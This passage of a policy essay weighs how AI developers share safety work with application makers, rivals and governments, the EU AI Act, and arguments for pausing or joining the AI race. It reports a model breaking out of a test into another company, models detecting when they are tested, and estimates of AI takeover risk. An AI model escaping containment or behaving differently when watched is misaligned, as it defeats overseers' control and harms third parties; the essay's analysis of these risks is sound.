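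An open-weight follower can't use some of the leaders' methods. It can copy a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't watch for suspicious users or close their accounts once people run the model on their own machines. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, and even when they publish one, the follower needs people who can apply it to its own model and check that it works.

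Courts may not accept the follower's argument either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case in which a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver counted as a breach of the duty of care, even though it was common practice to sail without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips a cheap safeguard can't excuse itself because its rivals skip it too. Signatories to the EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A follower that signs has in effect agreed to keep up on safety even if its models are less capable.

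### The state

Mensch made his plainest case for deferring to governments in May 2026, on the day Mistral announced a new focus on industry and defence. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry had far more legitimacy than a technology supplier to make those choices, and that soldiers knew their job and its dangers.

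There are good reasons to leave safety to governments. Nobody elected Mistral or Anthropic, and Anthropic's attempt to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons led to a legal fight with the Pentagon. A state can also impose rules on every developer at once, which removes the main reason each gives for not holding back alone.

But a government may have the right to set limits without knowing enough to set them well, since the developer is usually the first to learn what its model can do. And when the defence ministry is the customer, the body setting the limits is also the one they would inconvenience. Mensch did keep one responsibility for Mistral, choosing whom it works with, but the company gives up much of that choice whenever it publishes a model's weights.

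He has also opposed some of the rules governments wanted. In 2023 he argued that the EU could not regulate an "engine" apart from its use, and in 2024 he still wanted lawmakers to regulate how others used general-purpose models instead of the models themselves. He consistently accepted rules for products, but this approach would have left the state in charge of everything except the work that only the model's maker can do.

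EU lawmakers took only part of his advice. The AI Act divides the duties roughly as follows:

| Who | When the duties apply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | It offers the model in the EU | Document the model, give downstream developers the information they need, have a copyright policy |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The model has "high-impact capabilities" | All of the above, plus test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
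| Provider of a high-risk system, often a downstream developer | The product is for a sensitive use, such as hiring or critical infrastructure | Manage the product's risks and show that it meets the Act's requirements |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | It uses such a product in its work | Put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep logs |

A deployer or reseller takes on the provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system meant for something else to a high-risk use. Model providers have had duties since August 2025, while the duties for high-risk systems start later.

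The Act therefore gives application makers the tasks that depend on the setting of use, much as Mensch wanted, but leaves responsibility for a model's most dangerous abilities with whoever trained it. The reason, as Kierans and colleagues explain, is that a tool for ranking job candidates is risky because of what an employer does with it, whereas the underlying model may be dangerous before anyone uses it. The code of practice helps providers meet these duties. According to a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, they must manage four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

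It can be hard to tell from outside which of the two kinds a model is. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. News.at found that Mistral's documents don't make clear how the company classifies Large 4. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of data. Large 4 has about 52 billion active parameters (those it uses at each step), so it would cross the threshold at about 32 trillion tokens, a plausible amount of training data for a model of this size. If Large 4 did cross the threshold, some exemptions for openly licensed models would no longer apply to it.

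### What the developer has to do itself

A downstream developer can filter requests, write terms of use and put a person in charge of checking the output, but it can't choose what the model learned or what behaviour its training rewarded. It also can't stop a thief from copying the weights off the original developer's servers, and it has no say in how that developer uses the model internally. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems for long periods to speed up their own research, out of regulators' sight. A developer that relies on its customers for safety has nobody watching during this time, because the model has no customers yet.

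Elon Musk wants everyone at xAI to share the work of safety. In February 2026, thezvi posted complaints from former xAI employees, one of whom had called safety "a dead org" there. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that xAI did not need a "fake department" to calm outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi answered that both companies do have safety teams, and that safety should be everyone's job but a company still needs people dedicated to it.

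The complaints came from anonymous sources, and xAI's published work partly contradicts them. Nolan (2025) wrote that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the usual safety report. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published the following April, reports tests for malicious use, loss of control and dangerous abilities. xAI (2026) also updated its safety framework in June. Somebody at xAI must be doing this work, whatever Musk thinks of safety departments, but it is harder to tell how much power they have. Fortune (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had led research and safety efforts, left in February.

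A former engineer alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In a separate lawsuit, New Mexico alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that xAI ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If these allegations are true, employees treated safety as their job, but it made little difference because nobody with authority had the job of listening to them.

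Developers can hire outsiders to test their models, but this doesn't settle who is responsible when a test goes wrong. In August 2026, Meta said a model had broken into another company during a test, and blamed its contractor Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems. If Irregular ran the test and failed to seal it off, Irregular was responsible for that failure. But how a model behaves when it finds a way out depends partly on its training, which a testing contractor doesn't control. Meta also chose the contractor and could have insisted on checking the setup beforehand.

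Kierans and colleagues describe a rule from nuclear power that fits this case fairly well. Plant operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to put adequate security in place. By that standard, Meta would share responsibility unless it had checked Irregular's precautions and had good reason to trust them. The company the model broke into had no part in the arrangement and shouldn't have to work out which of the two firms made the mistake before getting compensation.

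### When delegation is defensible

A developer can reasonably leave a safety task to someone else if that person or body has accepted the task, gets access in time, has the means to do it, and can still undo the harm if something goes wrong. The four candidates compare as follows:

| Safety left to | Accepted the task? | Access in time? | Has the means? | Can undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
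| Application makers | Usually, for their own product | Yes for the product, no for training or internal use | For filters and oversight | They can withdraw the product but not the model |
| Outsiders examining open models | Rarely, as most are volunteers | Usually only after release | For finding faults, less often for fixing them | No |
| Rivals ahead | No | Only to their own models | For research | No |
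| The state | Partly, in the EU | Only if it hears before release | Depends on its experts | It can restrict a closed model but not recall weights |

Leaving safety to application makers is reasonable when a developer sells access to a closed model to a business with a known use, such as a hospital. The hospital has agreed to supervise the system, employs people who can do so, and can switch it off. The arrangement no longer works if the developer also publishes the weights, because most people who download them haven't promised anything. For the same reason, a developer can't rely on application makers to prevent a catastrophe that starts with someone else's copy of the model.

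Open release comes closer to meeting the conditions if the developer pays outside testers, gives them the model well before it publishes the weights, and is willing to cancel the release. Mistral's plan for Large 4 had some of these features. Testers had agreed to do the work and the model was still on Mistral's servers, so the company was no longer relying on whoever happened to look at the weights later. The plan would be more convincing if Mistral had said in advance which results would make it hold the model back.

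The case for relying on rivals is the weakest of the four. Anthropic may publish a method that Mistral can use, but it hasn't agreed to make Mistral's models safe and has no access to their training. A follower can defend saving money on research if it employs people to apply the results and delays release until they have done so, but it is then doing a substantial part of the safety work itself.

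Governments can accept the task by passing a law, and the EU has done so for some of it. Under the EU code, a developer must send the authorities a report on its model before or at release. A report on the day of release still leaves them time to demand changes to a closed model, but thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model by the time it arrives.

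## The case against joining the race at all

Developers who build carefully and developers who leave safety to others both assume that somebody will build powerful AI. Some critics reject that assumption. They think a careful developer makes it less likely that anyone will stop, so even a well-intentioned one should stay out of the race or leave it.

### Who holds this view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has warned for more than 20 years about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. MIRI admits that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and it doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment before the leading companies build superintelligence. It now thinks the best chance of survival is an urgent international pause on frontier development.

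Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website, they say they don't think any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They call the more cautious companies, such as Anthropic, "still reckless".

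Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, argues that Anthropic's part in the race will make it more likely that everyone dies, and that it happens sooner. He tells people not to work there on making models more capable, but has no strong view on whether they should do alignment research there.

Jacob Coxon had done the kind of work Samin objects to. A 27-year-old mathematician, he spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, and two days later the post had over 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but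 "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called entering such a race "a hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack (its internal chat system).

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to criticise the company. He said he still holds shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

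Coxon made some suggestions about what to do about the danger, though Forlini complained that he hadn't. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he wanted more coordination between AI companies and thought a temporary pause on improving models' capabilities could be necessary. He asked researchers still in the industry whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He was calling for everyone to change course together, rather than for Anthropic to close.

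Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The two men disagree less about the risk than about what someone who believes in it should do. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes the same point about Dario Amodei's September essay. Amodei repeated much of Coxon's diagnosis but committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to let independent evaluators in. Slowing down depended on other companies and governments.

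### Making the race look acceptable

If the company that talks most about extinction also sells some of the most capable models, a legislator may reasonably conclude that the danger is under control, since people don't normally sell a product they think might kill everyone. The company's safety framework can strengthen this impression, because it describes a responsible way to carry on, which is to test the model, add safeguards, and then build a bigger one. A proposal to stop building bigger models looks extreme by comparison.

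Connor Leahy and Gabe, who support a pause, describe how people who privately favour stopping can make a halt less feasible. They discussed pauses with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. Too many, they write, said that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but infeasible, and that they would keep quiet about it so that others would take their more modest proposals seriously. If enough people reason like this, policymakers never learn how many informed people want a halt. Employees of a frontier developer have an extra reason to keep quiet, since they would be calling for their own company to stop.

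An AI company's warnings may also be less convincing because it is still building the technology. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) replied that this was hard to take seriously, and that it was "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in if its competitors paused. One blogger's reaction is weak evidence, but lawmakers have encountered the same suspicion. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" that talk of extinction was a corporate PR stunt, because the concerns were decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic.

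Some evidence counts against the legitimacy argument. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk made news because Anthropic employs him to reduce that risk. An academic with the same estimate would have found it easier to sound independent but harder to get attention. The argument is therefore strongest against a company that warns of catastrophe in general terms while presenting its own way of building AI as good enough, and much weaker against one whose staff say openly that they don't have a plan.

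### Where the staff would otherwise work

The talent argument is that a careful developer recruits people who would refuse to work for its rivals. Samin says dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world, but wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, the company's reputation for safety adds workers to the race.

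Amodei partly confirms this. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. But he also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This suggests that many had other offers, some presumably from rivals. Anthropic hired Coxon himself from a competitor, OpenAI, and he later left without returning there.

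The harm done by recruiting someone depends on what that person would have done instead. If 70 of every 100 capabilities researchers at a careful developer would otherwise have worked for a rival, the developer adds only 30 people to the race. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good ones. Those 30 could matter a lot if they are unusually able, or if they would otherwise have worked on safety or for a government. The argument is weaker for alignment researchers, who may do more good with access to a frontier model, and this may be why Samin treats them differently.

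### The dispute over the baseline

Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. His critics accept this test but disagree about what would happen otherwise. Defenders of the company tend to imagine a less careful rival in its place, while the critics imagine a world with fewer companies, where a general halt might still have been possible.

The break-even rule for joining took r_o, the risk if an ordinary developer leads, as the risk of staying out. The critics replace it with a lower number, b, because if the newcomer had stayed out, everyone might have stopped. Joining then lowers the risk only if

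q(r_o − r_c) + (1 − q)d − (r_o − b) > a

For each point that b is below r_o, the maximum acceleration, a, that the newcomer can justify falls by one point. With the invented figures for a careful and influential developer (r_o = 20, r_c = 10, q = 0.3, d = 2), that maximum was 4.4 points, so if b is below 15.6, joining raises the risk even if it causes no acceleration.

That version assumes that a halt becomes impossible once the newcomer joins, which gives one company too much credit. Let h be the chance of a general halt if the developer stays out and h′ the chance if it joins. Suppose also, generously to the critics, that a halt removes the risk completely. Then b = (1 − h)r_o, and joining lowers the risk if

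(1 − h′)[q·r_c + (1 − q)(r_o − d) + a] < (1 − h)r_o

With the same invented figures, this gives:

| Chance of a halt if it stays out (h) | Chance of a halt if it joins (h′) | Baseline b | Limit on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 0% | 18 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 5% | 18 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 15% | 18 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 25% | 14 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 15% | 14 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 0% | 14 | −1.6 |

The case against joining depends on how much a newcomer would lower the chance of a halt, not just on how high that chance is. A newcomer that lowers it from 30% to 25% has a better case for joining than one that lowers it from 10% to zero. If a careful developer makes a halt more likely, by finding evidence of danger or lobbying for limits, the baseline argument favours joining.

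MIRI's position needs much less arithmetic. If r_c is as high as r_o and the newcomer's example doesn't make its rivals safer, joining has no benefit in the formula. Joining is then wrong if it lowers the chance of a halt even slightly.

Each additional company lowers the chance of a halt. If a halt needed every company's consent and each had an independent 80% chance of giving it, two companies would both agree 64% of the time, three would all agree 51% of the time, and nine only 13%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real companies' decisions aren't independent. Each would be more willing to stop if the others did.

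A government can impose a halt without the companies' consent, and this is closer to what MIRI wants. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the people who run AI companies would probably object loudly to a good plan. Under such a plan, an extra company does harm mainly by adding to the opposition. Its investors, customers and staff stand to lose from a halt, and Anthropic has also had public shareholders since its stock market debut in November 2026.

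Defenders of Anthropic reply that its investors would otherwise have put their money into OpenAI or another rival. The same research might then have gone on in fewer, larger companies. Governments would have had fewer companies to restrain, but each would have been richer and harder to restrain, and it isn't obvious whether that would have been better.

The baseline also depends on when the decision is made. In 2015, when OpenAI's founders were worried about a single rival, a newcomer could plausibly have made a large difference to whether anyone raced. In today's crowded field, one company matters much less. The argument is therefore much stronger against having founded these companies than for closing one today. But each founder could take the existing companies as given, so a series of newcomers could together eliminate the chance of a halt while each truthfully said that its own contribution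 was small.

### If one company quit

In June 2026, Anthropic responded to the case for one lab quitting alone. According to Dawn, the company said that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated slowdown. A lone pause would change which lab was ahead without creating the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

It is hard to dispute that other labs would keep racing if one left. Several rivals are within months of the frontier, and the US government wants them to keep going. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a cynical explanation for the race, in which people assume that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't, so they might as well get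 rich before they die. They warn that such explanations often oversimplify people's psychology but think this one may contain some truth. Anyone who reasons this way would see a rival's exit as an opportunity.

Smaller sacrifices also seem to gain little time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cited an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continued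 during the delay. A company that closed would remove much more from the race, at least until its staff found jobs elsewhere.

The second half of Anthropic's answer, that quitting alone wouldn't start a wider process, is less certain. A researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months drew over 150 million views by resigning. If a leading company shut down and said its own product was too dangerous to build, governments would find it much harder to ignore than a resignation. They might still do nothing, and the company could do this only once.

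People who leave also lose access to evidence. Coxon could say from experience that models detecting when researchers are testing them had become "a daily fact" of the work, but he can't report on the next model. MIRI's two decades of warnings did not stop the race, which suggests how hard it is to change the industry from outside. These are good reasons for some worried people to stay, but weaker reasons for a worried company to keep improving its models, because the company's evidence helps bring about a halt only if its leaders publish it and say they want one.

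Most of these replies don't refute MIRI's proposal, which calls for an international pause rather than for one company to quit alone. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that Sam Altman doesn't have the power to save the world. The replies work better against the idea that Anthropic could make the world much safer just by closing.

### If everyone had to stop

The objection that others would carry on doesn't apply to a halt that stops them too, unless governments couldn't agree on one or enforce it. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement acknowledging that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Labs can use that pressure as an excuse for racing, but it is equally a reason for outside intervention. Krueger told the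 Canadian committee that company heads want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe it is possible.

Amodei's statement of November 2026 doesn't separate the two kinds of halt. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

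Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is a reason against a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone, but it applies to a pause that also binds China only as a worry about cheating. The benefits of AI are mainly a reason against a worldwide halt, which would delay cures and economic growth for everyone. If Anthropic quit alone, its rivals would still supply most of those benefits. The belief that AI can be built safely is relevant to both kinds of pause, but it doesn't show that anyone can do so at the current speed, and Amodei himself wants to slow down.

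thezvi therefore wants Amodei to answer a question that he credits to the blogger Scott Alexander: would an indefinite pause be desirable if it included all relevant parties? If Amodei thinks so, thezvi argues, he should say it, and if he would oppose even that pause, he should admit that his other two reasons are enough for him. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, thezvi had already criticised him for ruling out strong measures on the ground that others would go ahead regardless.

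Anthropic only partly answers the question in its June statement. A company can favor having the option to pause without thinking that anyone should use it now. But Anthropic would give up little by answering clearly, since saying that it would welcome a pause binding everyone doesn't commit it to stopping first. A clear answer would also weaken the legitimacy argument, because nobody could then cite Anthropic's continued work as evidence that it sees no need for a halt. Amodei's promise to stop if building safely proved impossible is a poor substitute because, as thezvi points out, he doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out in time.

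Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei seems to think that good choices and a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably needs an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

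Such a pause would bind every American company but, at first, no Chinese one, so the objection about authoritarian states has some force here. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model trails by about three months, and talks could easily last longer than that. But thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself, and if he is right, the United States would have more time to negotiate than the gap suggests.

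## The case for backing one developer, and the ethics of the gamble

No worldwide halt to AI development is in force, so people who would welcome one still have to decide which developer to buy from, work for or invest in, and governments have to decide whose models to use. According to the lesser-evil argument, if somebody is going to take the risk anyway, these people and governments should favour the developer most likely to handle it well.

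The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this in autumn 2026, arguing against what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that worried companies, employees and countries should stop even if their rivals don't. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), summarises Alexander's reasoning before attacking it. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. He also thinks that careful companies stayed in the race in many of the futures that turn out well, so urging them to quit would ruin the fallback. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his second choice is a pause arranged among the companies most worried about alignment.

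Anthropic applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that democracies should lead because the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for using it. But a government that backs one company also concentrates power in that company. Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026).

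How much good a backer does depends on where its support would otherwise have gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of AI killing everyone is 10% if the careful developer leads and 20% if a rival does. A big customer that raised the careful developer's chance of leading from 30% to 31% would lower the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 8 million lives in expectation. A customer who switches from a rival mostly moves money from one developer to another. An investor who would otherwise have bought farmland adds money to the AI race, and could easily do more harm by speeding it up than good by changing who wins.

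Unconditional support also gives the developer little reason to stay careful. If its backers ask only that it be better than the rest, its own risk could rise from 10% to 19% without it losing any of them.

### Spending a lead on safety

Backing a careful developer makes more sense if the developer has a plan for using its lead. In the plan people usually have in mind, the developer races until its best model is about as capable as a model can be while the developer can still control it. It then stops improving its models and does alignment research until rivals have nearly caught up. It waits until then to take the most dangerous step, letting AI systems build much more powerful successors.

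In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 attributes this plan to Anthropic, calling it the company's "revealed strategy", inferred from how it behaves. CA23 thinks the plan ends in a gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that makes the world safe from other people's AI. Amodei rejects at least part of this description. He writes that the "race to the top" he wants is about setting an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, and that it doesn't require Anthropic to build powerful AI first. But Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints include a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

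CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed but first gives six arguments for it:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and few other plans for it are fully laid out.
- The plan might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.
- People today aren't especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gain power.
- Anthropic's current models are less misaligned than OpenAI's.
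- Commercial success helps a company influence policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Several of these arguments don't support the plan's final step, in which Anthropic stops and spends its lead on alignment. Better-behaved models, political influence and a good effect on rivals are reasons for Anthropic to be near the frontier whether or not it ever takes that step. If misalignment risk were negligible, Anthropic wouldn't need to take it. The argument about morality is uncomfortable because Anthropic's staff are people today too.

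One of CA23's main objections is that Anthropic's lead will probably be short, perhaps less than a month. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index support this. In August 2026, Anthropic's best model was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's, and a rival improving by 14 points a year would close that gap in about three weeks. If Lifland is right that making AI safe would take many years, a three-week lead would make almost no difference.

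The lead is longer if OpenAI stops too. The next developer in August was Moonshot, 5.2 points behind Anthropic, so the two leaders together would have had a lead of about four and a half months. This is a good argument for Alexander's second choice, because a careful developer could gain far more time by reaching an agreement with its closest rival than by beating it.

Defenders of the plan can reply that a month's lead will be worth more once AI systems do most of the research, but this is true only if AI speeds up the leader's safety work more than its rivals' progress. If AI doubles the speed of alignment research, a month's lead yields two months of work. If it also doubles the speed at which rivals improve their models, they close the gap in half the time, and the lead yields only one month of work, as it did before. So far the clearest evidence is about capabilities. METR, a nonprofit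 that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* (2026).

The developer also has to recognise when to stop. Stopping too early wastes its lead on models that don't yet show the serious problems, but if it waits too long, it will already have built something it can't control. The discussion thread *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* describes how the decision might go wrong. The warning signs are likely to be ambiguous at first, a more dangerous developer will still be training its own model, and nobody will be sure what to do with all the capabilities researchers.

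In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the thinking behind the plan. He compares Alexander's fallback with a US tech entrepreneur's openly domineering call to race ahead. He finds the tone very different but the plans "basically the exact same thing", because in both, the good guys build dangerous AI quickly to stay ahead of the bad guys. This is a little unfair to Alexander, since a company that spent its whole lead on alignment would behave differently from one that used it to dominate. But outsiders have to judge the plan before they know which the company will do, and a rival that expects domination has a strong reason to race harder.

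Amodei wrote in October that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic). In November he said that a delay to pretraining had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which is the kind of work the plan calls for. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date for pretraining, so outsiders can't confirm how long the delay was.

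Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The difference suggests how much of its lead Anthropic thinks it can give up on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day offer, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

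### Choosing a risk and accepting it

If one developer has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and another has a 20% risk, that is a good reason to prefer the first, but it doesn't show that a 10% risk is acceptable. People who argue for backing one developer often show that it is safer than its rivals and then treat its risk as acceptable for that reason.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Anthropic benefits from observers "grading on a curve". They note that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and argue that no ordinary industry would earn praise for restraint while taking such a risk. Zvi, who is friendlier to Anthropic, also thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough.

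The level of risk matters more than the ranking if even the best case is very dangerous. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates that building AI as fast as possible would carry about a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

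In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Nearly everyone would refuse the jump, and an expected-value calculation supports refusing. A 1% chance of four deaths is 0.04 expected deaths. If each person has 40 years left to live, the group would lose an expected 1.6 years of life to save a total of 20 minutes.

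Häggström extends the example to OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which had not yet happened when he wrote. He sees three main differences. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe from a new model. The stakes are far greater on both sides, since a useful AI is worth much more than five minutes, and eight billion lives much more than four. And the taxi driver, unlike OpenAI, asks his passengers first. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from OpenAI than from the driver. This is doubtful for the second, because the benefits could also be enormous, but convincing for the other two.

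A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Häggström uses a one-in-a-million chance, which still gives 8,000. He doesn't think this proves that taking such a chance is wrong, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd conclusions. This worry mostly goes away at 1%. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is about that high, and people take it seriously enough to wear seat belts. Häggström puts the risk from AI well above 10%.

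Some people openly accept a risk of this size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. He argues that AI might save humanity from plenty of other dangers. Häggström replies that developers can't apply such a limit separately to every model, because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At 1%, it would take 69. New models took first place on Epoch's index 17 times in the 28 months to June 2026, and at that rate 35 releases would take less than five years. Choosing the developer with half the risk would therefore add about five years, which is valuable but wouldn't make the series of gambles safe.

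### Saunders's principles

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he tries to work out when it is right to take such risks, with the Manhattan Project scientists in mind. He distrusts simply choosing whatever seems likely to have the best consequences, because people in a race may be misinformed or biased. He would rather they followed rules that limit the damage if they are wrong.

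Saunders's first rule is to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At the very least, some of the people making the decision should have no money or power at stake. He thinks even staff who have worked hard to make a system safe can't judge its dangers critically. He also criticizes Anthropic, the developer with the better reputation. When California was considering an AI safety bill, SB 1047, Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove a proposed state body that would have advised the attorney general and had no power to impose fines. Saunders thinks a responsible company would have tried to improve the proposed body instead. He gives Anthropic credit for later judging the amended bill workable.

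Saunders would also forbid imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming, independently reviewed evidence of net benefit. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times the harms wouldn't be enough, whereas ten times might be, and he thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom is probably too high. This is much stricter than the break-even rule for joining the race. In the invented case of a careful and influential developer, the benefits of joining were worth 4.4 points of risk. If joining sped up the race enough to add 4 points, the benefits would be 1.1 times the harm, which passes the break-even rule. To reach a ratio of ten, the developer could add no more than 0.44 points.

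Several of Saunders's other principles are meant to prevent unnecessary races. He says a developer is racing if it does something otherwise bad for the world in order to win, because it thinks its own victory would be better than a rival's. By this definition, a developer that plans to gain a lead and use the extra time for safety work is racing, even if it makes nobody else go faster. He thinks that before racing, a developer should find out how close its rivals are, compare how bad their victory would be with the dangers of the race, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation.

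The developer should also write down the conditions under which it would stop. Saunders admires the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. An AI company could stop without closing, by shifting its work from making its models more capable to making them more reliable. OpenAI's Charter promised something like an exit, but Saunders thought this was mostly unrealistic.

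Saunders admits that he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. This makes sense when a mistake is irreversible, but inaction can also cause irreversible harm, and supporters of going ahead usually begin their argument with that harm.

### Delay, refusal and consent

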